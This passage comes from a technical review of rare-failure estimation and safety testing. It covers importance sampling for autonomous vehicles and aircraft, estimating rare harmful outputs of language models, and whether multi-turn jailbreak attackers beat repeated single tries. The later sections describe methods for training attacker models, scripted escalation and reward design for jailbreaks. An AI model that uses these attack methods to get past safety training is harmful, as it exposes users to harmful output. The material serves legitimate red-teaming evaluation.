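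An exact version of the tester would collide in every run that starts where a collision is possible, and its collisions would have the same average log-likelihood as those from random simulation. In the two-car scenario, the average was −0.66 for the tester and −0.31 for random simulation, so the tester somewhat oversamples unlikely collisions. Weighting the collisions could correct for this, but Corso and colleagues left estimating the total failure probability to later work.

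### Sampling failures directly

Another approach treats the failure as evidence and infers which disturbances could have led to it. In *Model-Based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer use *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which starts from one list of disturbances and changes it repeatedly so that, over time, it visits lists in proportion to $f$. It chooses each change using the gradient, which shows how a small change in every disturbance would affect the outcome. Safe runs all have probability zero under $f$, so the gradient can't guide the search from a safe run toward failure. Delecki and colleagues therefore replace the sharp boundary between safety and failure with a narrow bell curve over the distance to failure.

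At the crosswalk, 78 per cent of the samples were collisions, compared with 0.05 per cent for random simulation. In the more likely collisions, the pedestrian barely changes pace and sensor errors mislead the car. The sampler also found collisions caused by the pedestrian's own movements, including the familiar one where the pedestrian walks into a stopped car. But the method needs a simulator that supplies gradients, so it does not work on a true black box.

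Such a sampler may also get the proportions wrong, because it tends to stay near the kind of failure where it starts. Delecki and colleagues therefore run several from different starting points, but the number of samples of each kind then depends partly on those starting points. In a test on a pendulum that a controller keeps upright, falls to one side had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 and falls to the other −28.1. The overall average of −24.7 implies that about two-thirds of the samples fell to the less likely side. The roughly 30 falls produced by random simulation averaged −18.4, which suggests that the true share of falls to that side is much smaller.

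Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, work without gradients. They train a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a complete list of disturbances by removing the noise in steps. Training starts from ordinary runs. In each round, they rank the runs by how close each came to failing and retrain the model on the closer ones, until a large enough share of its samples fail.

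Their hardest test is a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million ordinary runs. They ran two billion random simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core, to collect true failures for comparison. After training, 67 per cent of the diffusion model's runs failed, and 88 per cent of the true failures had at least one of these generated failures close by. With adaptive stress testing, 91 per cent of runs failed, but only 3 per cent of the true failures had a generated one close by. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find a single failure, so low coverage is not a defect by its own standard.

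### Confident underestimates

Weights can correct only for failures that the proposal produces. If a tester in the chat example always sends oou, its estimate settles at 0.081 × 0.2 = 0.0162, a third below the true value, and further runs make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

An estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every failure that can occur, but in practice this condition is too weak. Suppose the tester sends oou 99.8 per cent of the time and each of the other two sequences 0.1 per cent of the time. A batch of 500 conversations then has a 61 per cent chance of containing no ouu. In that case the tester would typically report about 0.016 with a standard error of 0.0015, which is nearly six standard errors from the truth. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because the other batches contain at least one ouu, with a weight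 of 9, and give estimates that are far too high.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer measured this problem on four systems. They estimated each system's true failure probability from ten million random runs, and the estimates ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs, as a percentage of the true value, and the spread between trials.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
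|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | −39 ± 99 | 15 ± 36 | 30 ± 55 | 39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy method | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | 63 ± 175 |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning proposal | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
| Their state-dependent proposal | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | 6 ± 10 |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method found only falls to one side, so it missed about half the failure probability in trial after trial. Its estimates varied little between trials, and an engineer who saw only that small spread would have trusted them. Random simulation was far less precise, but its large spread made that obvious. O'Kelly and colleagues' results contain a milder case of underestimation. For a looser definition of danger, their importance sampling gave 108 ± 10 per 100,000, while 1.3 million plain runs gave 133 ± 3.

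The more accurate proposal uses the state before each disturbance, so it can push the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer train it by minimising the average of $-\ln q(\tau)$ over failing trajectories. This penalises omissions, because the average grows without limit as the proposal's probability for any of those failures approaches zero. But they can only average over trajectories they have sampled, so a kind of failure that no run has come near adds nothing to the loss. Generative samplers have the same weakness. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a single model for a four-way intersection that missed collisions with cars from some of the roads because the scenarios were imbalanced. The remedy was to train a separate model for each scenario, which works when engineers already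 know how to divide up the problem. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a similar sampler covered 80 per cent of the failures from random simulation and missed some with unusual sideways movements.

A partial safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the nominal model. If every tenth run comes from that model, no weight can exceed 10, and the estimate is never much worse than one from random simulation with a tenth of the runs. This protects against missing a common kind of failure, but not one so rare that random simulation would also have missed it. Testers use importance sampling because of those rare failures.

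### Rare outputs of language models

Chat models have so many users that even very improbable outputs will occur. With 100 million conversations a day, an output with a probability of one in ten million would appear about ten times daily. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define *low probability estimation* as estimating how often a yes-or-no property of a model's outputs holds over a given distribution of inputs. They point out that random sampling almost always returns zero for such rare events, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They study a narrow version of the problem, estimating how often one particular token is the model's most likely next token when the input is random.

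*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of the same kind of event by splitting it into levels. The method scores each input by how close it comes to producing the token. It estimates the chance of reaching the first level, then the chance of reaching the second from the first, and so on, and multiplies the results. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ could become nine steps, each of which has about a one in ten chance and takes little compute to estimate. This method also underestimates the probability if it misses a route to the event.

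In both of these studies, the randomness is in the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the target's own random sampling leads to a harmful reply. They draw replies from a second model that produces harm more often, and weight each reply by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the second model. This would give the ideal tester the control over the last reply that it lacked in the chat example. But the tester now needs the target's probability for every token, which a public chat service may not provide.

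The method closest to the ideal tester is *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024) applies to text. The sampler extends many partial texts in parallel. A learned *twist function* scores how promising each one is, and the sampler copies the promising ones and drops others. An ideal twist function would give the expected final score of a partial text, as $V$ does, with tokens in place of turns. The paper also derives lower and upper bounds on the logarithm of the total probability-weighted score, which would be $\ln \mu$ if the score were 1 for harmful text and 0 otherwise. A wide gap between the bounds would be a sign that a confident estimate of $\mu$ may be too low. However, the upper bound needs at least one exact sample from the distribution of failures, which is hard to get when failures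 are very rare.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, bring proportional sampling to attacks. They train the attacker as a *generative flow network*, which learns to produce each prompt $x$ with probability proportional to its reward:

$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[\ln h(x, y)]\right) \cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

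Here $h(x,y)$ is a classifier's probability that reply $y$ is toxic, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is an ordinary language model that favours natural-sounding prompts. The attacker would sample from $f$ if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 1, the target always gave the same reply to the same prompt, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ matched the distribution of prompts that users write. The sum of the rewards over all prompts, which training also estimates, would then be $\mu$. As with the KL penalty, smaller values of $\beta$ move the attacker towards the most effective prompts.

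This attacker was weak against models with safety training. Only 12 per cent of its prompts drew a toxic reply from Google's Gemma 2B. Lee and colleagues collected the successful, natural-sounding prompts from its training and trained a new attacker to imitate them all equally. That raised the rate to 85 per cent, but equal weighting discards the proportions that the first stage had learned. The result supports variety more than proportional sampling. An attacker that maximised success reached 98 per cent on the same target, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another and failed completely on nine of ten other models. The varied prompts worked between 23 and 77 per cent of the time on all ten. Variety also helped make Gemma more resistant to attack. After training to refuse the varied prompts, it resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers better than after training on any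 other attacker's prompts.

A developer may also want to extrapolate from a small test to a large release. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability that it draws a given harmful output. The risk at scale depends on the worst query, and a million users will find worse ones than a thousand test queries contain. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow a regular pattern as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues model the natural logarithm of the highest probability as a power of the number of queries. Suppose that logarithm is −12 for the worst of 100 queries and −6 for the worst of 10,000. It halves with each hundredfold increase, so the forecast for a million queries is −3, a probability of 5 per cent. The forecast uses only the ten largest values in the test, and Jones and colleagues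 note that it is sensitive to which queries the test happens to include. It cannot account for a dangerous kind of query that is absent from the test.

### Probabilities over whole conversations

None of these language-model methods is sequential across turns. Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues proceed token by token within one text, and the others estimate the chance of a single output. Angell and colleagues say that an extension to several turns would require a model of how users respond to the replies they get. The existing mathematics covers this extension, because the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its messages. But the numerator of each message's weight, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, is missing, since text has no counterpart to the radar records used in the aircraft studies.

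The problem is much easier when the user's side of the conversation is fixed. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's successive answers to a mathematics question as a chain of states, estimates the chance of each transition between states, and uses these estimates to predict accuracy at later turns. The predicted accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The failures in this study are wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and they are common enough to count directly. The same calculation could give $V$ for harmful replies if researchers found states that summarise a conversation equally well.

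*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a model stays safe across turns. The simplest such bound multiplies together the worst-case probabilities for each turn, so if every turn is safe with probability at least 0.9, five turns are safe with probability at least $0.9^5 = 0.59$. The paper improves on this by dividing conversations into regions of similar meaning, with one bound for staying safely within a region and another for moving between regions. If staying is safe with probability 0.99 and a five-turn conversation contains only one risky move at 0.9, the bound rises to 0.86. The paper reports a bound about twice as high as the simple one. But the bound is based on the worst path through the regions, regardless of how likely a user is to follow it. A developer could use it to set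 an upper limit on the failure rate among ordinary users. In experiments on six language models, the measured safety was higher than the bound.

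## Does looking ahead find more than repeated tries?

A step-by-step search takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to train a policy or grow a tree of runs, and a five-message conversation uses five of the target's replies where a single message uses one. Researchers usually justify this computation by showing that conversations produce more failures than single messages, although a longer attack can do better for reasons unrelated to looking ahead.

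### Four sources of gain

Suppose a five-message attack succeeds more often than a single message. The *longer context* may explain the difference, because the target may answer the same request differently after four earlier messages and its own replies to them. The attacker may also have gained from *adaptation*, by rewording whatever the target refused, or from *planning*, by sending a message that achieves nothing by itself but makes a later one more likely to work. Or it may simply have drawn *more samples*, since five messages give it five chances of a harmful reply from a target that answers partly at random.

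Strictly speaking, only planning counts as looking ahead. Adaptation here means reacting within one conversation. An attacker can also learn from one conversation to the next, but that is not a reason to prefer longer attacks, because an attacker that sends only one message per conversation can do the same.

In the chat version of the three-step example, an attacker that picks each message at random, ordinary or unusual with equal chance, sends all eight sequences equally often and succeeds in (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5)/8 = 20 per cent of its conversations. An attacker that knows to send ouu succeeds in 90 per cent. The random attacker needs ten conversations to reach a similar chance, 89 per cent, of at least one success. Planning therefore saves about nine conversations per goal, and is worthwhile only if the attacker can learn the plan in fewer conversations than that or reuse it on many goals.

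### The repeated-tries calculation

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a single message works with probability $p = 0.1$, at least one of $n = 5$ independent tries works with probability $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. A five-turn attack that works 40 per cent of the time is therefore not evidence that the order of its messages helps.

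*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86 per cent over five turns and 35 per cent in a single turn, and attributes the difference to the attacker adapting during the conversation. However, five independent single-turn tries, each with a 35 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time.

But that figure is an upper limit, because extra tries help less when some goals are much harder than others, as some were for X-Teaming. If single messages work 60 per cent of the time on half the goals and 10 per cent on the other half, the average is still 35 per cent, but five tries succeed on only 70 per cent of goals overall. 86 per cent would be a gain over that baseline, so researchers have to measure the success rate of repeated tries rather than calculate it from the average.

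A comparison can be unfair even when both methods get the same number of attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) tests single prompts and conversations of up to six turns on the same harmful goals, with one attempt each, and finds that the conversations expose more weaknesses. But a six-turn conversation uses six replies from the model, while a single prompt uses one, and a different attack program wrote the single prompts.

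### Tree search against random simulation

The cleanest comparison comes from aviation, where Lee and colleagues gave their tree search and plain random simulation the same amount of time on the same laptop. Both methods worked on 100 two-aircraft encounters of at most 50 steps each and returned the best run they had found when time ran out. Tree search does computation that random simulation doesn't need, and matching the methods by time instead of by number of runs takes that extra computation into account.

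Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions in any encounter, at any of the time limits. Tree search found them in more encounters as the limit rose. Zero successes in 100 encounters implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that random simulation would succeed in fewer than about 3 per cent of such encounters. Tree search succeeded in 18 per cent in the main experiment. It also had the higher average return, but that is a less demanding test because a run that only comes close to a near mid-air collision can still score well.

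Longer runs and extra computing time can't explain this result. Neither can reacting to chance events during a run, because the tester's seeds fix everything that happens. But random simulation is a weak baseline, since it never uses the outcome of one run to choose the next. The comparison did not include an optimiser that revises a whole list of seeds after each run, which would also learn from earlier runs but without building each run step by step. The experiment therefore shows that learning from earlier runs helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain depends on choosing one step at a time.

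Evidence on that narrower point is mixed. In the highway tests by Humeniuk and colleagues, a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed lists of manoeuvres beat one step-by-step learner but lost to another with a better reward.

### People against automated attacks

Much of the early case for multi-turn testing of chat models rests on attacks by humans. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks by experienced red teamers on four defences built on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The successful attacks, together with those from a smaller test on biosecurity knowledge, form a dataset of 537 conversations and 2,912 messages, or about five messages per conversation. The table gives success rates in per cent. The automated attacks all send a single message.

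| Defence | People, several turns | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0 | 0 |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which used a different set-up. Even so, people succeeded on more than 70 per cent of requests against two defences on which no automated attack had exceeded 6 per cent. A developer who relied on the automated tests would have badly overestimated how safe those defences were.

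The study is much weaker evidence about turns, because Li and colleagues did not give the human and automated attacks the same number of turns, queries or tries. Up to three people worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each. They could send any number of messages and change the target's temperature. The automated attacks ran at their default settings. In the biosecurity test, people spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

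Li and colleagues also report that 92 per cent of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. But people who are free to continue a conversation have little reason to start a new one, so we can't tell from this figure how often they would have succeeded with a series of separate single messages. Li and colleagues suggest restricting red teamers to one turn in future work.

Their table shows that extra tries can almost double the success rate, even when each try is a single message. Against DERTA, the best of six automated attacks succeeded on 35 per cent of requests, but for 68 per cent of requests, at least one of the six succeeded.

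*M2S* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effect of turns. It folds a multi-turn attack into a single prompt, which keeps the attacker's words but removes the target's intermediate replies and the attacker's chance to react to them. *M2S* presents the folded prompts as a way to combine the effectiveness of conversations with the lower effort of single prompts. If a folded prompt succeeds almost as often as the original conversation, most of the attack's effectiveness came from what the attacker wrote rather than from the turns.

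### Learning to use one message or two

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare attackers that differ mainly in how many messages they write, and count every query to the target. They use three tasks. In the first, the target fails if it says it made a mistake when a user disputes its correct answer. In the second, it fails if it ignores a preference the user stated earlier. The third is an ordinary jailbreaking task. The attackers are small Qwen3 models, and the table gives their success rates in per cent, averaged over five targets.

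| Method | Withdrawing a correct answer | Ignoring a preference | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests from a benchmark | 4.4 | 25.0 | not tested |
| Attacker without training | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Attacker trained on existing conversations | 10.4 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Attacker trained on the target, one message | 41.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
| Attacker trained on the target, two messages | 38.7 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

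Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45, 19 and 77 per cent for attackers trained on the target, after a few thousand queries. These averages use the better of the one-message and two-message attackers for each target, so they are not results for multi-turn attacks alone.

On two of the three tasks, the largest gain comes from training the attacker against the target. A one-message attacker can be trained just as well, because the learning happens between conversations, not within them. Adding a second message raised the average on one task, lowered it slightly on another and more than halved it on jailbreaking. The two-message attacker still found some failures in later turns that the one-message attacker had missed.

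The preferences task is an exception to the advantage of training, since the fixed tests found more failures on average than either trained attacker. But it has only 20 test cases, and on the two largest targets the two-message attacker succeeded 13 and 16 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for the fixed tests.

In a separate experiment on one target, Huang and colleagues trained attackers to write one, two or three messages, for the same number of passes through the training data. Both the success rate and the number of successes per query fell as messages were added. A longer conversation uses more queries per pass, so the longer attacks did worse despite using more queries.

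The drop on jailbreaking means that training failed to find good two-message attacks, not that a second message is useless. An attacker with two messages could open with a greeting and then send its best single message, so it should rarely do much worse than an attacker with one. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer conversations make it harder to tell which message earned the reward, and that the untrained attacker favours direct approaches over indirect ones. In one test, having the attacker state a strategy before writing each message raised its success rate from about 40 to almost 80 per cent. This also suggests that the difficulty is in exploring the options.

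### Planning every message in advance

An attacker can plan ahead without adapting to the target. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write all of the attacker's messages before the conversation starts. The attacker then sends them in order, whatever the target replies.

One reason to use a fixed script instead of adapting to replies is that there are far fewer scripts to search. Suppose an attacker chooses among four messages at each of five turns, and the target's replies fall into three kinds. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible scripts. An attacker that adapts needs a choice for every possible history of replies. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 such histories, so there are $4^{121}$ possible policies. A neural network does not learn each choice separately, but it still has far more to explore than a search over scripts.

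The other reason is *intent drift*. An attacker that responds to a polite deflection may follow it and end up in a harmless discussion of the same subject. Feng and colleagues therefore reward a plan according to the final reply $r_T$ and the original goal $q$:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment}(r_T, q)\,\big[\text{Risk}(r_T) + \text{Detail}(r_T)\big]$$

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. A reply with risk 0.8 and detail 0.9 gets 0.85 if it fully answers the goal (alignment 1), but 0.17 if its alignment is 0.2.

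On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the attacker succeeded on an average of 80.1 per cent of goals across three targets, with one attempt per goal. Only the final reply counted, so the earlier turns gave it no extra chances to succeed, which removes one of the four sources of gain. Adaptation is also impossible by design. The success must come from the plan and the context it creates, or from a well-written last message that would have worked alone. Feng and colleagues report that the attacker beat all the single-turn attacks they tested, but those attacks used fewer queries and did not share its training.

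In principle, the best attacker that reads replies is at least as good as the best script, because it can ignore the replies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for trained attackers. It compares a reply-reading attacker with a SEMA attacker supplied by SEMA's developers. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the same classifier judged the replies. The reply-reading attacker could send at most five messages. The table gives success rates in per cent.

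| Target | AdvBench, reads replies | AdvBench, SEMA | HarmBench, reads replies | HarmBench, SEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 90.8 | 93.3 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.3 | 96.6 | 86.0 | 75.5 |

Both attackers trained on AdvBench goals. SEMA is ahead by about 3 points on average on new AdvBench goals, but the attacker that reads replies is ahead by about 9 on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that scripts may overfit to strategies that suit the training goals, while an attacker that reads replies can adjust when the goals change.

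That is plausible, but the two attackers also differ in other ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs against GPT-4.1, while Feng and colleagues trained SEMA against small Llama models. The attacker that reads replies also stops as soon as it succeeds, so any of the target's five replies can count. If the test scored SEMA only on the target's final reply, as Feng and colleagues do, SEMA had fewer chances to succeed.

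The rewards differ as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each message by the reply it receives, so a refused message gets almost no reward from this score, even if it prepares a later success. A second judge rewards a well-paced series of messages, regardless of their results. SEMA's reward depends on how the whole conversation ends. The comparison is therefore between an attacker that adapts but has little incentive to plan and one that plans but cannot adapt, so it doesn't show how well an attacker that did both would perform.

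Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained single-message versions of their attacker. On HarmBench, the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 79.5 per cent of goals with one message, compared with 91 per cent in a conversation. Two single messages would succeed on 96 per cent of goals if each independently had a 79.5 per cent chance. Goals vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the gain from conversation is too small to show that it did anything a second try would not.

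### What a matched test would hold fixed

Differences in budget can change which attack looks best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, with the same limits on turns, retries, queries and the number of strategies an attack may try. Under these equal limits, some attacks lost much of their advantage and the ranking changed. Changing the judge also changed the measured success rates substantially.

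Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks. Most of the differences in success came from the part that writes the messages. Rewording messages after a failure and deciding when to retry or start again brought moderate gains. When the rest of the attack was strong, repeatedly sampling from one fixed strategy could work about as well as inventing new ones. All five attacks use multi-turn conversations, so the benchmark does not compare them with sending the same number of single messages.

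*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to an equal comparison. It gives each multi-turn attack one conversation of at most five turns and adjusts the single-turn attacks to use roughly as many queries. PAIR, for example, can revise its prompt over five queries. Such an attack can adapt and try repeatedly but doesn't accumulate context, so it is a useful control for testing whether that context helps.

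A full test would give every version of an attack five replies per goal and vary one source of gain at a time.

| Version of the attack | Target sees earlier messages | Attacker reads replies | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate messages | No | No | Each reply |
| Five separate messages, revised after each reply | No | Yes | Each reply |
| Script written in advance | Yes | No | The whole conversation |
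| Conversation without planning | Yes | Yes | Each reply |
| Conversation with planning | Yes | Yes | The whole conversation |

The five separate messages are the baseline for repeated tries. Revising them after each reply adds adaptation, and keeping them in one conversation also adds context. The planned conversation differs from that one only in planning. Comparing the planned conversation with the script would show what reading replies adds for an attacker that already plans.

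Everything else has to stay the same: the target and its temperature, the goals, the judge, the length of the replies, and the model that each attacker starts from. The scoring rule matters too, because counting any harmful reply gives the attacker five chances to succeed, while counting only the last reply gives it one. Training needs its own budget, measured in replies from the target, because an attacker like DialTree needs few messages in the test only after sending a great many in training.

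To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, the test also needs about 200 goals per version if the success rates are 80 and 90 per cent, and almost 700 if they are 85 and 90 per cent. Using the same goals for every version would reduce these numbers. Researchers would still have to train each version several times, because DialTree's results varied considerably between training runs and more goals would not reduce that variation.

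## How should credit for a failure be divided among the steps?

Huang and colleagues suspected that their two-message attackers trained badly because it was hard to tell which message had led to the reward. Deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome is called *credit assignment*. A tester that assigns credit wrongly will repeat useless steps that happened to come before a failure, and drop useful ones because a later mistake kept them from producing a failure.

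### Credit as a change in the chance of failure

An ideal rule credits each step with the change it makes in the chance of failure. In the chat version of the three-step example, with messages drawn from the nominal model, that chance is 0.0248 before the first message of the sequence ouu. It rises to 0.027 after the first message, 0.09 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The credits are therefore 0.0022, 0.063 and 0.81, so the last message gets 93 per cent of the total and the second nearly all the rest. If the target then gives the harmful reply, the chance rises to 1, but no message is credited with this last 0.1 because it is due to luck.

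When the only reward comes at the end, the credit for choosing $x_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$A^{\pi}(s_t, x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, x_t\right] - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

This difference is the advantage of a single step. The expectation is taken over the target's possible replies, so a message gets no extra credit for a lucky reply. The ideal sampling policy for estimating failure probabilities uses ratios of the same values instead of differences.

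The credit also depends on who will choose the remaining messages.

| Who chooses the messages | Chance at the start | After o | After ou | After ouu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nominal model | 0.0248 | 0.027 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| An attacker that picks o or u with equal chance | 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| The best attacker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best attacker earns no credit for any of its messages, because it was always going to send them. Only departures from its plan change the chance of a failure. For example, an unusual opening would lower that chance by 0.4. Training uses the current attacker's values, because credit depends on whether a message did better than that attacker's usual choice. These values change as the attacker learns, so the credit has to be estimated repeatedly.

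The simplest alternative is to give every step the final score. All three messages in a successful ouu conversation (ordinary, unusual, unusual) then get the same credit, which is wrong for that conversation. But if the attacker is equally likely to choose an ordinary or an unusual message at each step, 69 per cent of its successful conversations have an ordinary first message, 87.5 per cent have an unusual second message, and all have an unusual third. Over many conversations, this method therefore still favours the right messages.

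Final outcomes are a noisy way to judge a single message. An ordinary opening succeeds 27.5 per cent of the time and an unusual one 12.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference from final outcomes, the attacker needs about 110 conversations with each opening. If it already knew the chance of success after each opening, it could compare them directly. Better credit assignment therefore mainly makes learning faster, and only if the estimates of those chances are good. A systematic error in the estimates can lead the attacker towards worse messages, however many conversations it has.

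A tester can measure the values directly by resuming the transcript at each point and letting the attacker finish the conversation many times. With 25 continuations, an estimated chance of one half has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Doing this after each of the first four turns of a five-turn conversation takes up to 250 replies from the target, compared with five for the original conversation. Researchers therefore look for substitutes that need fewer replies.

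### Critical moments in driving

In adaptive stress testing, the reward itself assigns part of the credit. Its log-likelihood term penalizes unlikely disturbances at the step where the tester chooses them, so the tester doesn't have to work out which steps made a trajectory unlikely. The reward reflects a disturbance's benefit only at the end of the run. There, the miss distance gives different scores even to runs without a failure, and those scores can be divided among the steps.

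Tree search divides the final result among earlier steps by comparing the average returns $Q$ of seeds tried after the same list of earlier seeds. The difference between two seeds' averages estimates how much the choice between them mattered. The compared runs have the same beginning because the simulator replays it exactly. The estimates are noisy, though, because first seeds in the aircraft study averaged only about six visits each.

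A tester that trains a neural network has no such tree. The truck tester of Warner and colleagues kept shifting the other vehicle's apparent position to the right before making the leftward shift that caused the crash. Poor credit assignment may explain this, since the useless rightward shifts came before the crash and shared in its reward.

Credit is harder to divide on long drives, because most of the time nothing the tester does affects whether the car crashes. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore train the surrounding vehicles only on safety-critical states. They remove the other states from each run and join the critical ones together, so a run of 1,000 steps might shrink to five.

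The argument for this concerns variance. A basic policy-learning method estimates the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ from

$$\hat{g} = G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G$ is the return of the run. If the choice in some state has no effect on the return, that state's term averages to zero, because the probabilities of the available choices always add up to 1. In any one run the term isn't zero, however, and it adds noise. Removing it leaves the average of $\hat{g}$ unchanged and lowers its variance. If the terms are equally noisy and uncorrelated, cutting 1,000 of them to five reduces the variance by a factor of 200, so the tester needs about one two-hundredth as many runs for the same precision.

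Feng, Sun and colleagues report that their trained vehicles make safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving does, without biasing the estimated crash rate. They tested the method on a real automated car surrounded by simulated traffic, on highway and urban test tracks. The speed-up is for the whole method, including importance sampling, so it does not measure how much the better credit assignment contributes.

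The variance argument also assumes that the removed states don't affect the outcome. At the crosswalk, a rule that discarded the harmless-looking states while the pedestrian is still on the kerb would stop the tester from learning how to set up the collision. The risk is greater in conversations, because an escalation attack consists largely of messages that look harmless, and there are no distances or speeds to indicate which ones matter.

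### One score for the whole conversation

Many of the trained attackers learn by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the method behind DialTree. It has no learned value function and gives conversation $i$ a single advantage $\hat{A}_i$, measured against other conversations about the same goal. For each token, the update then tries to increase

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

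Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability under the attacker that wrote it. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within the stated limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token from a successful conversation by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further.

GRPO was designed for a single output, where one advantage is enough. When all the messages in a conversation share one advantage, each message's weight depends on how the average is taken. Park and colleagues average over all the tokens in a conversation, so a 200-token message has twice the weight of a 100-token one. *Not All Turns Matter* averages within each message first, so long and short messages have equal weight.

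### Rewards for single turns

Researchers can add a separate reward for each turn to the final one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *TROJail*, where the advantage of turn $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}^{o}_{i} + \lambda\,\hat{A}^{h}_{i,t}$$

The first term is the conversation's outcome, which is the same for every turn. The second scores each message with heuristics that reward relevance to the goal and control how risky the message looks.

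A heuristic can reward a property that has little to do with success. According to *Not All Turns Matter*, TROJail and SEMA both implicitly give more weight to a message's similarity to the goal in later turns. But in successful attacks, that similarity did not rise strongly from turn to turn. Against one target, its lower quartile fell from 0.40 at the first turn to 0.32 at the fifth. In the same tests, TROJail succeeded on 70.0 per cent of goals on average, while a GRPO attacker of the same size, trained only on the outcome, succeeded on 72.4 per cent. The two used different training code, so this doesn't prove that the heuristics did harm, but it gives no evidence that they helped.

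Scoring each message by its own reply, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as proper credit assignment, is a defect for an attacker that plans ahead. In ouu, the first two messages would earn nothing, although the second raises the chance of failure under the nominal model from 0.027 to 0.09.

Their baseline adds a smaller problem because it pools messages from every position in the conversation into one group. Later replies tend to be more harmful, so opening messages usually fall below the group's average. This shift adds noise, but it is the same for good and bad openings and cancels out over many updates, unlike the missing credit for later success.

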